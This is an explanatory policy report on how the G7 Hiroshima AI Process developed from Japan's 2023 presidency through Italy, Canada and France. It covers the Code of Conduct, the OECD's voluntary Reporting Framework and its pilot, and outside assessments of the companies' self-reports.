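# The Hiroshima AI Process after Japan's G7 presidency: Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025

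## What did Japan hand over at the end of 2023?

Through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), the Group of Seven (G7) develops common, voluntary norms for advanced artificial intelligence. The G7 is an informal forum of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. G7 leaders launched the HAIP at a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, while Japan held the chair, to address generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content on request). By December, the members had agreed on principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, and a plan for further work. Italy took over the chair for 2024 and Canada for 2025.

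### How the G7 works

The G7 presidency rotates yearly among the seven member countries in a fixed order, and the EU never holds it. The group has no secretariat, budget or permanent staff. According to *G7*, by Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the presidency proposes the agenda, organises the preparatory meetings and drafts the final documents, including the leaders' communiqué. The host therefore has a good deal of influence over the group's work during its own year, but much less the year after.

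Most of the negotiating happens before the leaders meet. Each leader has a personal representative, the "sherpa", who works on the communiqué for months. Ministers for particular fields also meet and issue declarations, and the leaders traditionally include the most important conclusions in their own text. For example, the digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, in April 2023 and adopted the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which has an annexed action plan for making different tools for trustworthy AI work together. The leaders welcomed that plan in Hiroshima three weeks later.

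None of these texts is legally binding. They carry political weight because many other countries and international organisations look to what the G7 decides, as Germany's Federal Ministry of Health explains in *The Group of Seven*.

A project that one G7 presidency starts can lapse without anyone deciding to end it, because the next host has its own priorities, no permanent staff keep the work moving, and no government has a legal duty to return to it. Critics say the group often lacks follow-through, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Britain, for example, gave trade its own series of meetings for the first time during its 2021 presidency. By June of that year Schneider-Petsinger (2021), in *Why the G7 trade track must last beyond UK presidency*, was already urging Germany and Japan, the next two hosts, to keep the meetings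 going.

As a remedy, the Washington think tank CSIS (2024) proposed an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, who would manage the agenda together and follow issues through. It remained a proposal. According to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto, Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry were still arguing for a troika in 2025, along with a permanent secretariat.

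Two existing arrangements reduce the problem a little. Since 2009 an Accountability Working Group has reported on whether members keep their promises, though its annual reports cover only one or a few policy areas and it publishes a comprehensive report only every three years. A project can also be run by an organization outside the G7. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the leaders launched at Genoa in 2001, has its own staff and money, so it does not need a place on every summit agenda.

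### From the May summit to the December agreement

The HAIP's original mandate covered only 2023. In their Hiroshima communiqué of 20 May 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) told "relevant ministers" to set up the process through a working group, for discussions on generative AI "by the end of this year". They suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as topics.

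In Japan, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose responsibilities include telecommunications policy, took the lead among the digital ministers. The G7 leaders also encouraged the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to supply analysis and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to conduct projects. The OECD is an intergovernmental body that collects data and develops policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. In 2019 its members adopted a set of AI Principles, which the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standards for AI. GPAI is an intergovernmental partnership that runs practical AI projects, now with the OECD's support.

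Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had proposed the process himself, and he put an adviser, Hideki Murai, in charge of a cross-ministry team, according to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), a report from the Yomiuri newspaper. His personal backing helps to explain how quickly the work moved after that, but that kind of advantage does not transfer to the next host.

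On 7 September MIC hosted an hour-long video conference for the digital ministers to review progress. They had a new OECD report to work from, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which presented the members' answers to a questionnaire about the technology's opportunities and risks. MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) records that the ministers agreed that a code of conduct for AI developers was urgent and settled its basic outline. They left principles for everyone else until the end of the year.

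On 30 October, two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, the leaders published the first finished texts, 11 Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) welcomed both texts and asked the ministers to finish two more by the end of the year. These were a Comprehensive Policy Framework to bring everything together and a work plan for taking the process further. The request for a work plan lifted the time limit the leaders had set in May.

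The digital ministers adopted both on 1 December, again by video. MIC's minister, Junji Suzuki, chaired the HAIP part of the meeting. Five days later the leaders endorsed the results in the G7's *Joint Statement* (2023), which has one paragraph on the HAIP and also covers Ukraine, Russian diamonds and pandemic funding. In the closing lines the leaders named the subjects for Italy's presidency, including gender equality, AI and irregular migration.

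### The Comprehensive Policy Framework

The Framework has four parts, and they address different people. The two versions of the Guiding Principles count as a single part.

| Part | Date | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OECD report on generative AI | 7 September 2023 | G7 governments, as a basis for their discussions |
| Guiding Principles for developers (11 principles) | 30 October 2023 | Organisations developing advanced AI |
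| Guiding Principles for all AI actors (the same 11 and a twelfth) | 1 December 2023 | Everyone who designs, develops, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI |
| Code of Conduct (11 actions) | 30 October 2023 | Organisations developing the most advanced AI |
| Project-based cooperation | 1 December 2023 | G7 governments and partner bodies such as the OECD and GPAI |

Only the principles for all AI actors and the project-based cooperation were new in December. In their statement, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) accepted that some of the 11 principles make sense only for developers, and asked others to follow the principles "when and as relevant and appropriate". A hospital that uses an AI system, for example, can hardly test it for every danger before release, but it can report a fault. The twelfth principle encourages users to improve their own and other people's digital literacy, including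 their understanding of disinformation, and to share what they learn about new risks.

The cooperation projects included a Global Challenge, meant to find and test ideas for countering disinformation, which the OECD, GPAI and the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO, were already preparing. The ministers wanted further projects to evaluate labels for AI-generated material and ways of tracing content to its originator. They also listed two initiatives that involved only some members: a research arrangement between the United States and the EU, and a donor partnership on AI for development between the United States, Britain and Canada.

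Ministers and leaders called the package the first successful international framework of its kind, which is true only in a narrow sense. The OECD's AI Principles were four years older, and the HAIP texts openly build on them. The G7 added a code of conduct for leading AI companies and laboratories, with some detail about the dangers they should look for.

### The Code of Conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is "voluntary guidance", open to universities, public bodies and civil society groups as well as companies. The headings of its 11 actions match the 11 Guiding Principles almost word for word, but the Code gives more detail about what developers should do under each one. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists the headings and principles side by side.

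Three of the actions concern finding and reducing risks. Developers should test their systems before release and throughout their use (action 1), watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release (action 2), and adopt and disclose policies for managing risk (action 5). Two others concern reporting and sharing information. Developers should publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses (action 3), and share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia (action 4).

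Action 6 covers security, which includes protecting model weights (the numbers a system learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it) from outsiders and disloyal staff. Action 7 covers content provenance, meaning evidence of where content came from. Developers should use watermarks or similar methods, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI output. The next three actions are broader. Developers should give priority to research on safety and social risks (action 8) and to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9), and they should support international technical standards (action 10). Action 11, the last, covers data protection and intellectual property, including copyright. Its wording is soft. The G7 "encouraged" developers to put safeguards in place and told them to comply with applicable law.

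Under Action 1, the most detailed in the Code, a company's own staff and independent outsiders should both test a new AI model in a secure environment at several points, especially before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The G7's list of dangers to consider includes a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, finding and exploiting security holes in software, interfering with critical infrastructure, or copying itself. The list also covers discrimination, breaches of privacy, disinformation, and single events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. The company should then reduce the risks it has found and keep records of its data, tests and decisions. Under Action 3, it should also publish a transparency report for each significant new release,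 including the red-teaming results.

The G7's Code of Conduct sets no pass mark for testing, so each company decides how much testing is enough and which results should stop a release. The company also decides whether its model is "advanced", because the Code sets no threshold for size or ability.

The drafters deliberately kept both the Guiding Principles and the Code somewhat abstract so that members with different positions on AI regulation could accept them, according to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024). In the same publication, Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, called including any specifics at all "a great achievement" and stressed that the work had taken seven months. Matsuo's official role made him hardly a neutral judge, but action 1 does list specific dangers. The G7 also treated the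 Code as provisional. Developers were to follow it while governments worked out "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and each country could apply it in its own way.

### What the work plan left open

The work plan the ministers adopted on 1 December is less than a page long. It begins with a plan to continue "under Italy's G7 presidency next year", and most of the rest is unfinished work.

The largest gap was support outside the G7. The ministers wanted the Guiding Principles and the Code to promote safe AI worldwide, but the governments behind them were the seven members and the EU. The work plan therefore put outreach to "partner governments" first, at international forums and at any other opportunity. It did not set a target number of countries or specify what a supporting country would have to do. Japan responded in May 2024 with the Friends Group, a voluntary group of supporting countries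 that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *AI Diplomacy*.

It was harder to monitor whether developers followed the Code. A developer could back it by issuing a statement, and some did so at once. The American company Inflection AI published *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, in which it praised the Code for building on commitments that companies had made at the White House in July. Outsiders had no common way to check whether such a company had changed its practice. The G7 had recognised this in the Code, where it committed to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms". In December the ministers repeated that commitment in nearly the same words and passed it on to Italy's presidency, but they still promised only to develop a proposal, in consultation with the OECD and others. They also planned a website listing the organisations that commit to the Code,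 but the list would not show whether those organisations followed it. The tool that eventually resulted, the Reporting Framework, opened on the OECD's website in February 2025, according to MIC's *Reporting Framework*.

Other tasks were even less clearly defined. The ministers intended to review and update both the Guiding Principles and the Code "as necessary", but gave no date for a first review, although they expected the technology to change quickly. They set no deadlines within Italy's year, allocated no money and named no government to lead any of the work.

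One part of the follow-up would be based in Japan whichever country held the G7 chair. The Japanese government was planning a GPAI centre in Tokyo for research on generative AI, and the G7 ministers expected the projects it supported to help put the HAIP's results into practice.

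## What did Italy's presidency commit to, and what was delivered?

Italy took over the December work plan on 1 January 2024, including the promise to propose a way to monitor whether developers follow the Code of Conduct. Over the next year, the G7 and the OECD acted on that promise by developing the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that organisations fill in and publish. The OECD put it online in February 2025, about five weeks after Italy's term ended. The OECD does not check the answers, and people who have studied them disagree about how valuable they are.

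### The ministers' declaration of March 2024

The G7's industry, technology and digital ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. Much of their declaration covers subjects other than AI, such as undersea cables, semiconductors and quantum technology. Italy's own AI priorities were the use of AI in government and in smaller companies. The ministers planned a toolkit on government use and a report on company use, both due before the end of Italy's presidency.

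They listed three actions for the HAIP in Annex 3. First, they would spread the Guiding Principles and the Code to more countries and organisations through events, shared information and an online resource. Second, they would "identify, develop, and introduce" tools for monitoring how organisations apply the Code. Third, they would continue the joint projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, including the Global Challenge on disinformation.

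On monitoring, this went further than December's promise of a proposal. The ministers said monitoring was meant to make developers of advanced AI more accountable and to show what effect the Code was having. But it would cover only organisations that volunteered, and unlike the toolkit and the report, it had no deadline.

G7 documents often refer to this text as the "Trento Declaration", which is easy to confuse with the separate *Trento AI Declaration*, a one-page statement issued at an event on the future of the HAIP. The signatories of that statement were 16 companies (among them Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft), two think-tank experts, and government representatives from Japan, Italy and Canada, the G7 hosts for 2023, 2024 and 2025. They promised to work towards AI adoption in businesses, particularly small ones, and in the public sector. On the Code, they only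 stressed the importance of working together on the details of implementing it, and none of the companies promised to follow it or report on it.

### What the leaders added in Apulia

G7 leaders adopted their communiqué in Apulia on 14 June. They welcomed Japan's new Friends Group and committed to a reporting framework for the Code. They also set the first deadline for this work, calling for a pilot before the digital ministers met again in October.

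The leaders also promised a "brand", a label that would identify organisations taking part in the framework. The communiqué's preamble made only one other concrete AI promise, an action plan on AI in the world of work. A label gives companies a reason to volunteer because they can show it to customers, but its value depends on what an organisation has to do to earn it, which the leaders did not specify.

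These promises received little outside scrutiny. The AI chapter of the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) assesses the promise about AI in the workplace but not the reporting framework.

### The pilot

The OECD drafted the questionnaire under the supervision of the G7's working group of digital officials, with help from companies, universities and civil society groups. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT, for example, joined the OECD's task force for designing it, according to *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide from the University of Tokyo.

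The OECD then tested the draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024. The Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports 20 participating organisations in 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms specialising in AI compliance and auditing. The countries included every G7 member except France and Italy.

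The OECD reported in December, in *Towards a Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), that participants found the draft covered AI governance thoroughly and matched the Code well. They also complained about repetitive questions, unclear instructions, unexplained terms and overlap with other voluntary schemes, and worried about what would happen to confidential information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

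In its July draft, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the OECD asked organisations how they identify "the risks referenced in Action 1", and printed the Code's list of dangers above the question. In the final version, it left out the list and asked more generally about "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse", a change that had consequences later.

### From Cernobbio to the launch

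The digital ministers met again in Cernobbio, near Como, on 15 October. By then Italy had finished most of its other digital projects, including the toolkit for AI in government, but not the HAIP work. In the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), the ministers discussed the pilot and aimed to "advance" the framework by the end of the year. They were still working towards a brand "under the Italian Presidency". They did not mention the Global Challenge.

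The working group did complete the text. Italy's Department for Digital Transformation announced in *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* that the questions were final and that an online interface would follow in early 2025. The OECD launched it on 7 February, with a first reporting deadline of 15 April. Thirteen companies had already pledged to take part, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several of Japan's largest technology firms. Twelve of them had reports online by 23 April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

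Italy's promise of a brand was probably kept only after its term ended. The OECD did not mention a brand when it launched the framework, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a post about the first round of reports, still only suggests an official logo as a way to attract more participants. The OECD now recognises participants under the brand. An organisation can qualify by describing what it does, whether or not that meets the Code's standards, and the OECD warns that recognition neither endorses an organisation's practices or systems nor certifies that it complies with the Code.

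### How the first version worked

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Each section's heading lists the numbers of the related actions in the Code. Some actions, such as support for technical standards (action 10), come up in several sections.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the Code |
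|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance, incidents and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Showing which content comes from AI | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Benefits for people and the world | 4 | 9 |

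Only one question, on whether an organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, has a yes-or-no answer. The rest call for free text of any length, and some combine several subjects. Question 1e, for instance, covers the measurements an organisation uses to evaluate risk, whether outsiders can report faults, and whether it rewards people who do.

An organisation fills in the form online and ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes them in full under the organisation's name, without reviewing or verifying them. Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI could take part if its home country belonged to the OECD or GPAI, or had adopted the OECD's AI Principles. That rule excluded organisations from 13 countries in the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

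The OECD encourages participants to update their reports every year, but this is voluntary. Of the 25 organisations that published a report in 2025, 16 had published another by 19 November 2026, according to the OECD's table of submissions. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not.

### Two answers to the same question

Organisations had a lot of freedom, including in how they defined risk. In the opening question, the OECD asked how each one defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks".

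According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company addresses the gravest dangers through its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for scoring how capable a model is in several risk categories. If a model scores "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it releases the model. If a model scores "Critical", the safeguards must be in place before OpenAI develops it further.

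OpenAI also classifies risks across the company by type, such as security or reputation, and by how likely and how harmful they are. It then treats each risk as acceptable, as needing mitigation, or as unacceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to redesign the system, refer the decision upwards or avoid the risk. It lists eight areas that it monitors, including help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, false or misleading output, privacy and bias.

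The answer describes how OpenAI sorts risks and which ones it has in mind. It does not include the thresholds between the levels, the test for "sufficiently", or any model's scores.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, answered with a single sentence in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its own Transparency Hub. It answered most of the other questions the same way. The hub may well contain more detail than OpenAI's paragraphs, but anyone comparing the two companies has to leave the OECD's site, and Anthropic can change its own pages after filing the report.

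### The first reports and the OECD's analysis

The OECD published the first round of 19 reports in April 2025. They came from some of the largest AI developers and from much smaller organisations, including a South Korean preparatory school and a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, which was the first to report.

By late November, 24 organisations had joined the framework, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States, but none from France, Italy or the United Kingdom. French organisations joined in large numbers in 2026, but the OECD's table still lists none from Italy. Of the 16 companies that signed the *Trento AI Declaration*, 11 are not in the table, including Meta and Oracle. Some of the 11 mainly use AI or provide services around it, but the framework is open to such companies too.

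On 25 September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), which compared the reports of 20 organisations across the questionnaire's seven subjects and presented the results as "preliminary insights". The OECD's current web page for the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number of reports analysed as 25. That cannot be right, because only 20 had appeared by September and the other five followed between October and December.

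The analysis found large differences between organisations. Bigger technology firms tended to have more advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies with consumer products published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Many organisations worked with governments and universities, but fewer worked with civil society. Most told users when AI was involved, but watermarks and similar technical tools were rare outside a few large firms.

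Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also noticed in the results that organisations often referred to EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. Most of them were based outside the EU.

Several participants also told the OECD that the exercise had helped them internally, because technical staff, lawyers and executives had to agree on who was responsible for what. This is some of the more useful evidence in the analysis because it concerns an effect of the framework itself, which the participants could observe.

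Other findings are weaker. For example, the OECD concluded that investment in AI safety is growing, but it had no earlier round to compare with and had not asked for amounts. All 20 organisations had chosen to take part and had described themselves, so the results are weak evidence about developers in general. The results also can't show what effect the Code has had, because the OECD asked organisations what they do, not what they changed because of the Code. In March 2024, the ministers had given assessing that effect as one of the two purposes of monitoring.

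### Can outsiders rely on the reports?

The OECD supports the framework because it makes organisations' reports comparable. At the launch, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented "comparable reporting" as a way to build trust in AI. When the OECD (2025) announced its analysis, Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, argued that answering the same questions gives organisations common reference points. Good practices can then spread, governments are less likely to impose conflicting requirements, and smaller firms can adopt AI with more confidence. On this view, the scheme has to be voluntary and fairly undemanding, because it works only if many organisations join and write openly.

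The objection is that reporting is voluntary and nobody checks the reports. A company with poor practices can choose not to report, or can describe its practices favourably, and the framework imposes no consequence for either.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough outside assessment, supports parts of both positions. It draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed, used or observed the framework. Bogen, Kerry and their colleagues work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both in Washington. Their independence is limited because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon Web Services by publication.

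Bogen and colleagues considered the framework an important advance, but the reports were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some wrote as AI developers and others as AI users. Bogen and colleagues recorded lengths from 9 pages for a small German consultancy to 60 for Microsoft. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents.

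Most answers were also too general to verify. Organisations often did not distinguish measures they had already introduced from ones they were planning or testing. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which invited companies to confirm that they had a policy without explaining what it involved. They also suggested that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to give more.

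*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, points to a more basic gap, that a company could describe its process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces. The July 2024 draft would have made this harder because it tied the question about identifying risks to the Code's list of risks.

Better questions can fix part of the problem. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which replaced the first version in 2026, the question about classifying risks has a list of boxes to tick, so readers can compare the answers. But a ticked box is no easier to verify than a paragraph, and verifying either requires someone outside the company to examine what it does.

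As a modest step in that direction, Bogen and colleagues proposed that organisations state which parts of their reports an independent auditor had reviewed, who the auditor was, when the review took place, and what it found. Readers could then tell which claims had been checked, although an organisation could still choose to have nothing audited.

Participants objected when University of Tokyo researchers, who interviewed 11 of them, proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports. They argued that a ranking would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part, a view the OECD repeated in its post on the first round. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would probably score worse than one that hides it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies also have a less creditable reason to object, since easier comparison could expose gaps in their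 own practices.

The incentive to take part is already weak. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report when Bogen and colleagues counted. They suggested that governments and large customers could favour organisations with good reports when awarding contracts or funding.

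## How did Canada's presidency and later G7 statements treat the process?

When Canada took over the G7 presidency in January 2025, the Code of Conduct was finished and the Reporting Framework was weeks from opening. Canada used both to encourage small and medium-sized firms to adopt AI, and G7 leaders set no new tasks for developers of advanced systems. In 2026, under France's presidency, the digital ministers endorsed the HAIP again as part of their work on secure AI, but the leaders did not mention it at their summit.

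### The Kananaskis statement

Canada hosted the G7 leaders at Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June 2025. In their statement on "AI for Prosperity", they promised to speed up the use of AI in government, help smaller firms adopt it, deal with its energy demand, and widen access to it in developing countries.

The leaders mentioned the HAIP under two of these headings. To help smaller firms, they promised tools that would increase "business and consumer confidence and trust in AI adoption", partly by using the HAIP's results. On developing countries, they named six initiatives through which they would coordinate their efforts, including the Friends Group and the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which Italy had launched to work with African countries.

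In an annex, the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap, the leaders reasoned that small firms using powerful technology need to reassure their customers, and that the HAIP's principles could help if turned into practical tools. They therefore promised to work with smaller firms, developers, standards bodies and GPAI members to study the difficulties of deploying AI. They also promised to publish a toolkit for organisations that deploy AI and to raise awareness of the Reporting Framework.

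The leaders set no deadline for these promises, although they gave their ministers until the end of the year to produce a work plan on AI and energy. They did not ask developers to do anything under the Code, and they did not mention the review of the Code that the ministers had planned in 2023.

The chair's summary of the G7 (2025) covers the whole summit, but its main text mentions neither the HAIP nor AI by name. The G7 Research Group counts one item in the summary's list of commitments as a commitment on AI.

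### The workshop and the toolkit

Canada held an online workshop on 24 July, five weeks after the summit. The workshop and a follow-up survey attracted more than 260 participants from 26 countries, including people from governments, companies, non-profit organisations and universities. Their comments went into the G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a short guide mainly for firms that have fewer than 250 employees and use AI systems someone else has built.

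Participants most often named three of the Guiding Principles as hard for small firms to apply. These were principle 1, on reducing risks before and during use, principle 2, on watching for problems after release, and principle 10, on technical standards. The toolkit has some simple advice on each:

- **Before using AI:** A firm should think about what could go wrong, even if it only wants help with schedules or orders, and whether AI suits the job at all. If the risk is higher than usual, it should consider buying from a trusted supplier that has tested the system and explains how to use it properly.
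- **Once the system is running:** The firm should keep checking it. If a customer service chatbot regularly gives wrong information, or people can get it to do things it wasn't meant for, the firm may need the developer's help to fix it.
- **On standards:** The firm can look for suppliers whose products conform to AI standards, and should try to join the discussions in which industry sets them.

The rest is mostly a guide to other resources, including a Canadian government list of pre-qualified AI suppliers, a Canadian standard for organisations with fewer than 500 employees, and an OECD database where a firm can look up AI incidents in its own industry.

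The G7 also recommends the HAIP reports as a way to learn how other organisations handle risk. For choosing a supplier, it points firms to the Canadian list and an OECD catalogue of assessment tools. That is sensible because nobody checks the HAIP reports, but it leaves the reports only a small part in assuring customers, which the leaders had wanted the HAIP to do.

The toolkit also makes an odd choice of principles. It reprints the G7's 11 principles for developers, although the G7 has a version for all AI actors. One of the 11 is about protecting model weights, which a shop that uses a chatbot does not have. The toolkit deals with this by turning developers' duties into questions for a buyer to ask. A small firm can do little more than ask, but this leaves its safety largely dependent on its supplier.

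### The Montréal declaration

Canada's presidency ended with a meeting of industry, digital and technology ministers in Montréal. In their declaration of 9 December, the ministers reported that they had led the promised work with companies and other groups and published the toolkit (G7, 2025). They gave more space to the SME AI Adoption Blueprint, another product for smaller firms, which collects policy options for governments and examples of businesses using AI.

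The ministers credited the Reporting Framework with making AI providers more accountable and helping users trust them. They also encouraged the OECD to "explore opportunities" to make participation easier, and to provide guidance that would help people understand the published reports. They attached no date or money to this request, but it concerned a real weakness, since Bogen and colleagues, who were studying the reports at about the same time, found them hard to compare.

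It is harder to judge whether the G7 kept its promise to publicise the framework. According to the OECD's table of submissions, five more organisations published reports between the summit and the end of 2025. Two were Japanese, and the others came from Denmark, India and the United States. No Canadian organisation joined in those months, although two companies in the TELUS group had reported in the spring. The table can't show whether the G7 prompted any of the five to take part.

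### From Apulia to Kananaskis

The leaders had a different use for the HAIP in 2025 than they had in Apulia a year earlier.

| | Apulia, June 2024 | Kananaskis, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main use of the HAIP | Following how developers apply the Code | Building trust so that smaller firms adopt AI |
| Tasks | A reporting framework and a brand | Joint work on deployment, a toolkit, and publicity for the framework |
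| Deadline | A pilot before the ministers met in October | None |
| Friends Group | Welcomed as a new source of support | Listed among six initiatives for developing countries |
| Description of the AI they wanted | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Secure, responsible, and trustworthy" |

Some of the difference may reflect the length of the texts. The leaders issued a single communiqué of 19,795 words in Apulia and nine documents totalling 6,140 words at Kananaskis, according to John Kirton of the G7 Research Group in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026).

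The G7 has kept the new adjectives. At Kananaskis the word "safe" appeared only in the title of the 2024 action plan on AI at work, and the ministers used the new phrase in Montréal and Paris the following May. The G7 did not explain the new wording in any of these texts. The nearest thing to an explanation is Kirton's argument in *G7 AI Governance* (2025) that the G7 deliberately shifted the emphasis from AI's risks to its rewards in the Kananaskis statement. But he was comparing Kananaskis, where only eight AI commitments dealt with risks, with Canada's previous summit, at Charlevoix in 2018, where 21 of 24 did. He does not discuss the change of wording since Apulia.

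Kirton also counts the AI commitments leaders made at each summit, finding six at Hiroshima in 2023, 25 in Apulia in 2024, and 47 in the Kananaskis statement on AI. The leaders wrote more about AI each year, but these counts are of little use for judging the HAIP. The instruction to set up the whole process is one of the six commitments from 2023, and it counts the same as any single promise made in 2025. The group also splits sentences, so its 2018 list counts one promise to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people in AI as three commitments. The totals cover only summits, so they leave out the ministers' declarations, where the G7 did much of its work on the HAIP.

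The counts also don't show whether governments kept their commitments. The group scores that separately, and *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports average compliance of 91% with the Kananaskis commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology. It doesn't list the commitments included in that figure, so there may be none on the HAIP.

The Kananaskis summit could be read as diluting the HAIP. G7 leaders had earlier asked developers to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Less than two years later, they used the process mainly to reassure small firms' customers and did not mention such dangers in their statement.

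Another reading is that the process had moved from drafting to use. The Code and the questionnaire were finished, so the obvious next step was to publicise them and help more organisations apply them. This explains the toolkit and the publicity well, but not why the leaders left out unfinished work, such as reviewing the Code or finding out whether it had changed what developers do. The charge of dilution seems fair on those two points.

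### Version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework

By March 2026 the OECD was revising the questionnaire and inviting organisations to test a new version, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Organisations from seven countries took part in the pilot. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May at a Paris event run by Tech7, one of the outside groups that contribute to the G7's work, and the G7's digital ministers met in Paris the next day (OECD, 2026).

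The new version classifies an organisation as a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, and lets it concentrate on the questions that suit its role. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, and linked the form to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The seven subjects are essentially unchanged.

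Yasushi Masaki (2026), a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, expected the simpler process to help small and medium-sized firms in particular. The OECD based the changes on the pilot and on feedback, but they also fit the ministers' request in Montréal for easier participation.

The ministers had also wanted readers to have help with the reports, and in November 2026 OECD staff began a series of articles explaining the new ones. The second article, *Governing agentic AI*, covers 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks that agents bring. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach, rather than just the model. One of these eight was a firm of fewer than ten people.

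These findings are good evidence that the process is being used. The OECD can now ask organisations about a technology that was much less important when the G7 wrote the Code, and it can count their answers, although those answers are self-reported.

### Paris and Evian

On 29 May 2026 the G7 digital and technology ministers (2026) discussed the HAIP under "Promoting Secure AI" rather than in their section on adoption by smaller firms. In the same section they warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The Code had covered these dangers, but the leaders had left them out at Kananaskis. The ministers raised them again without using the word "safe", so the change of adjectives is a poor guide to which risks the G7 takes seriously.

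The ministers "acknowledged" the HAIP and "commended" the revised framework, which they called a key platform for making different approaches to AI risk more coherent. They supported efforts to bring in more participants and welcomed the Friends Group's new Action Plan. They did not ask for a review of the Code or for evidence of its effects. They planned separate discussions with the OECD, and with members of an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, on making risk assessments easier to compare.

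In the section on smaller firms, the ministers built on Canada's Blueprint and announced a new tool to help firms judge how ready they are for AI. They did not mention Canada's toolkit based on the Guiding Principles.

The ministers also pointed to "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the Reporting Framework. The OECD had not published a report since December, so this claim seems to have rested largely on companies' pledges for version 2.0.

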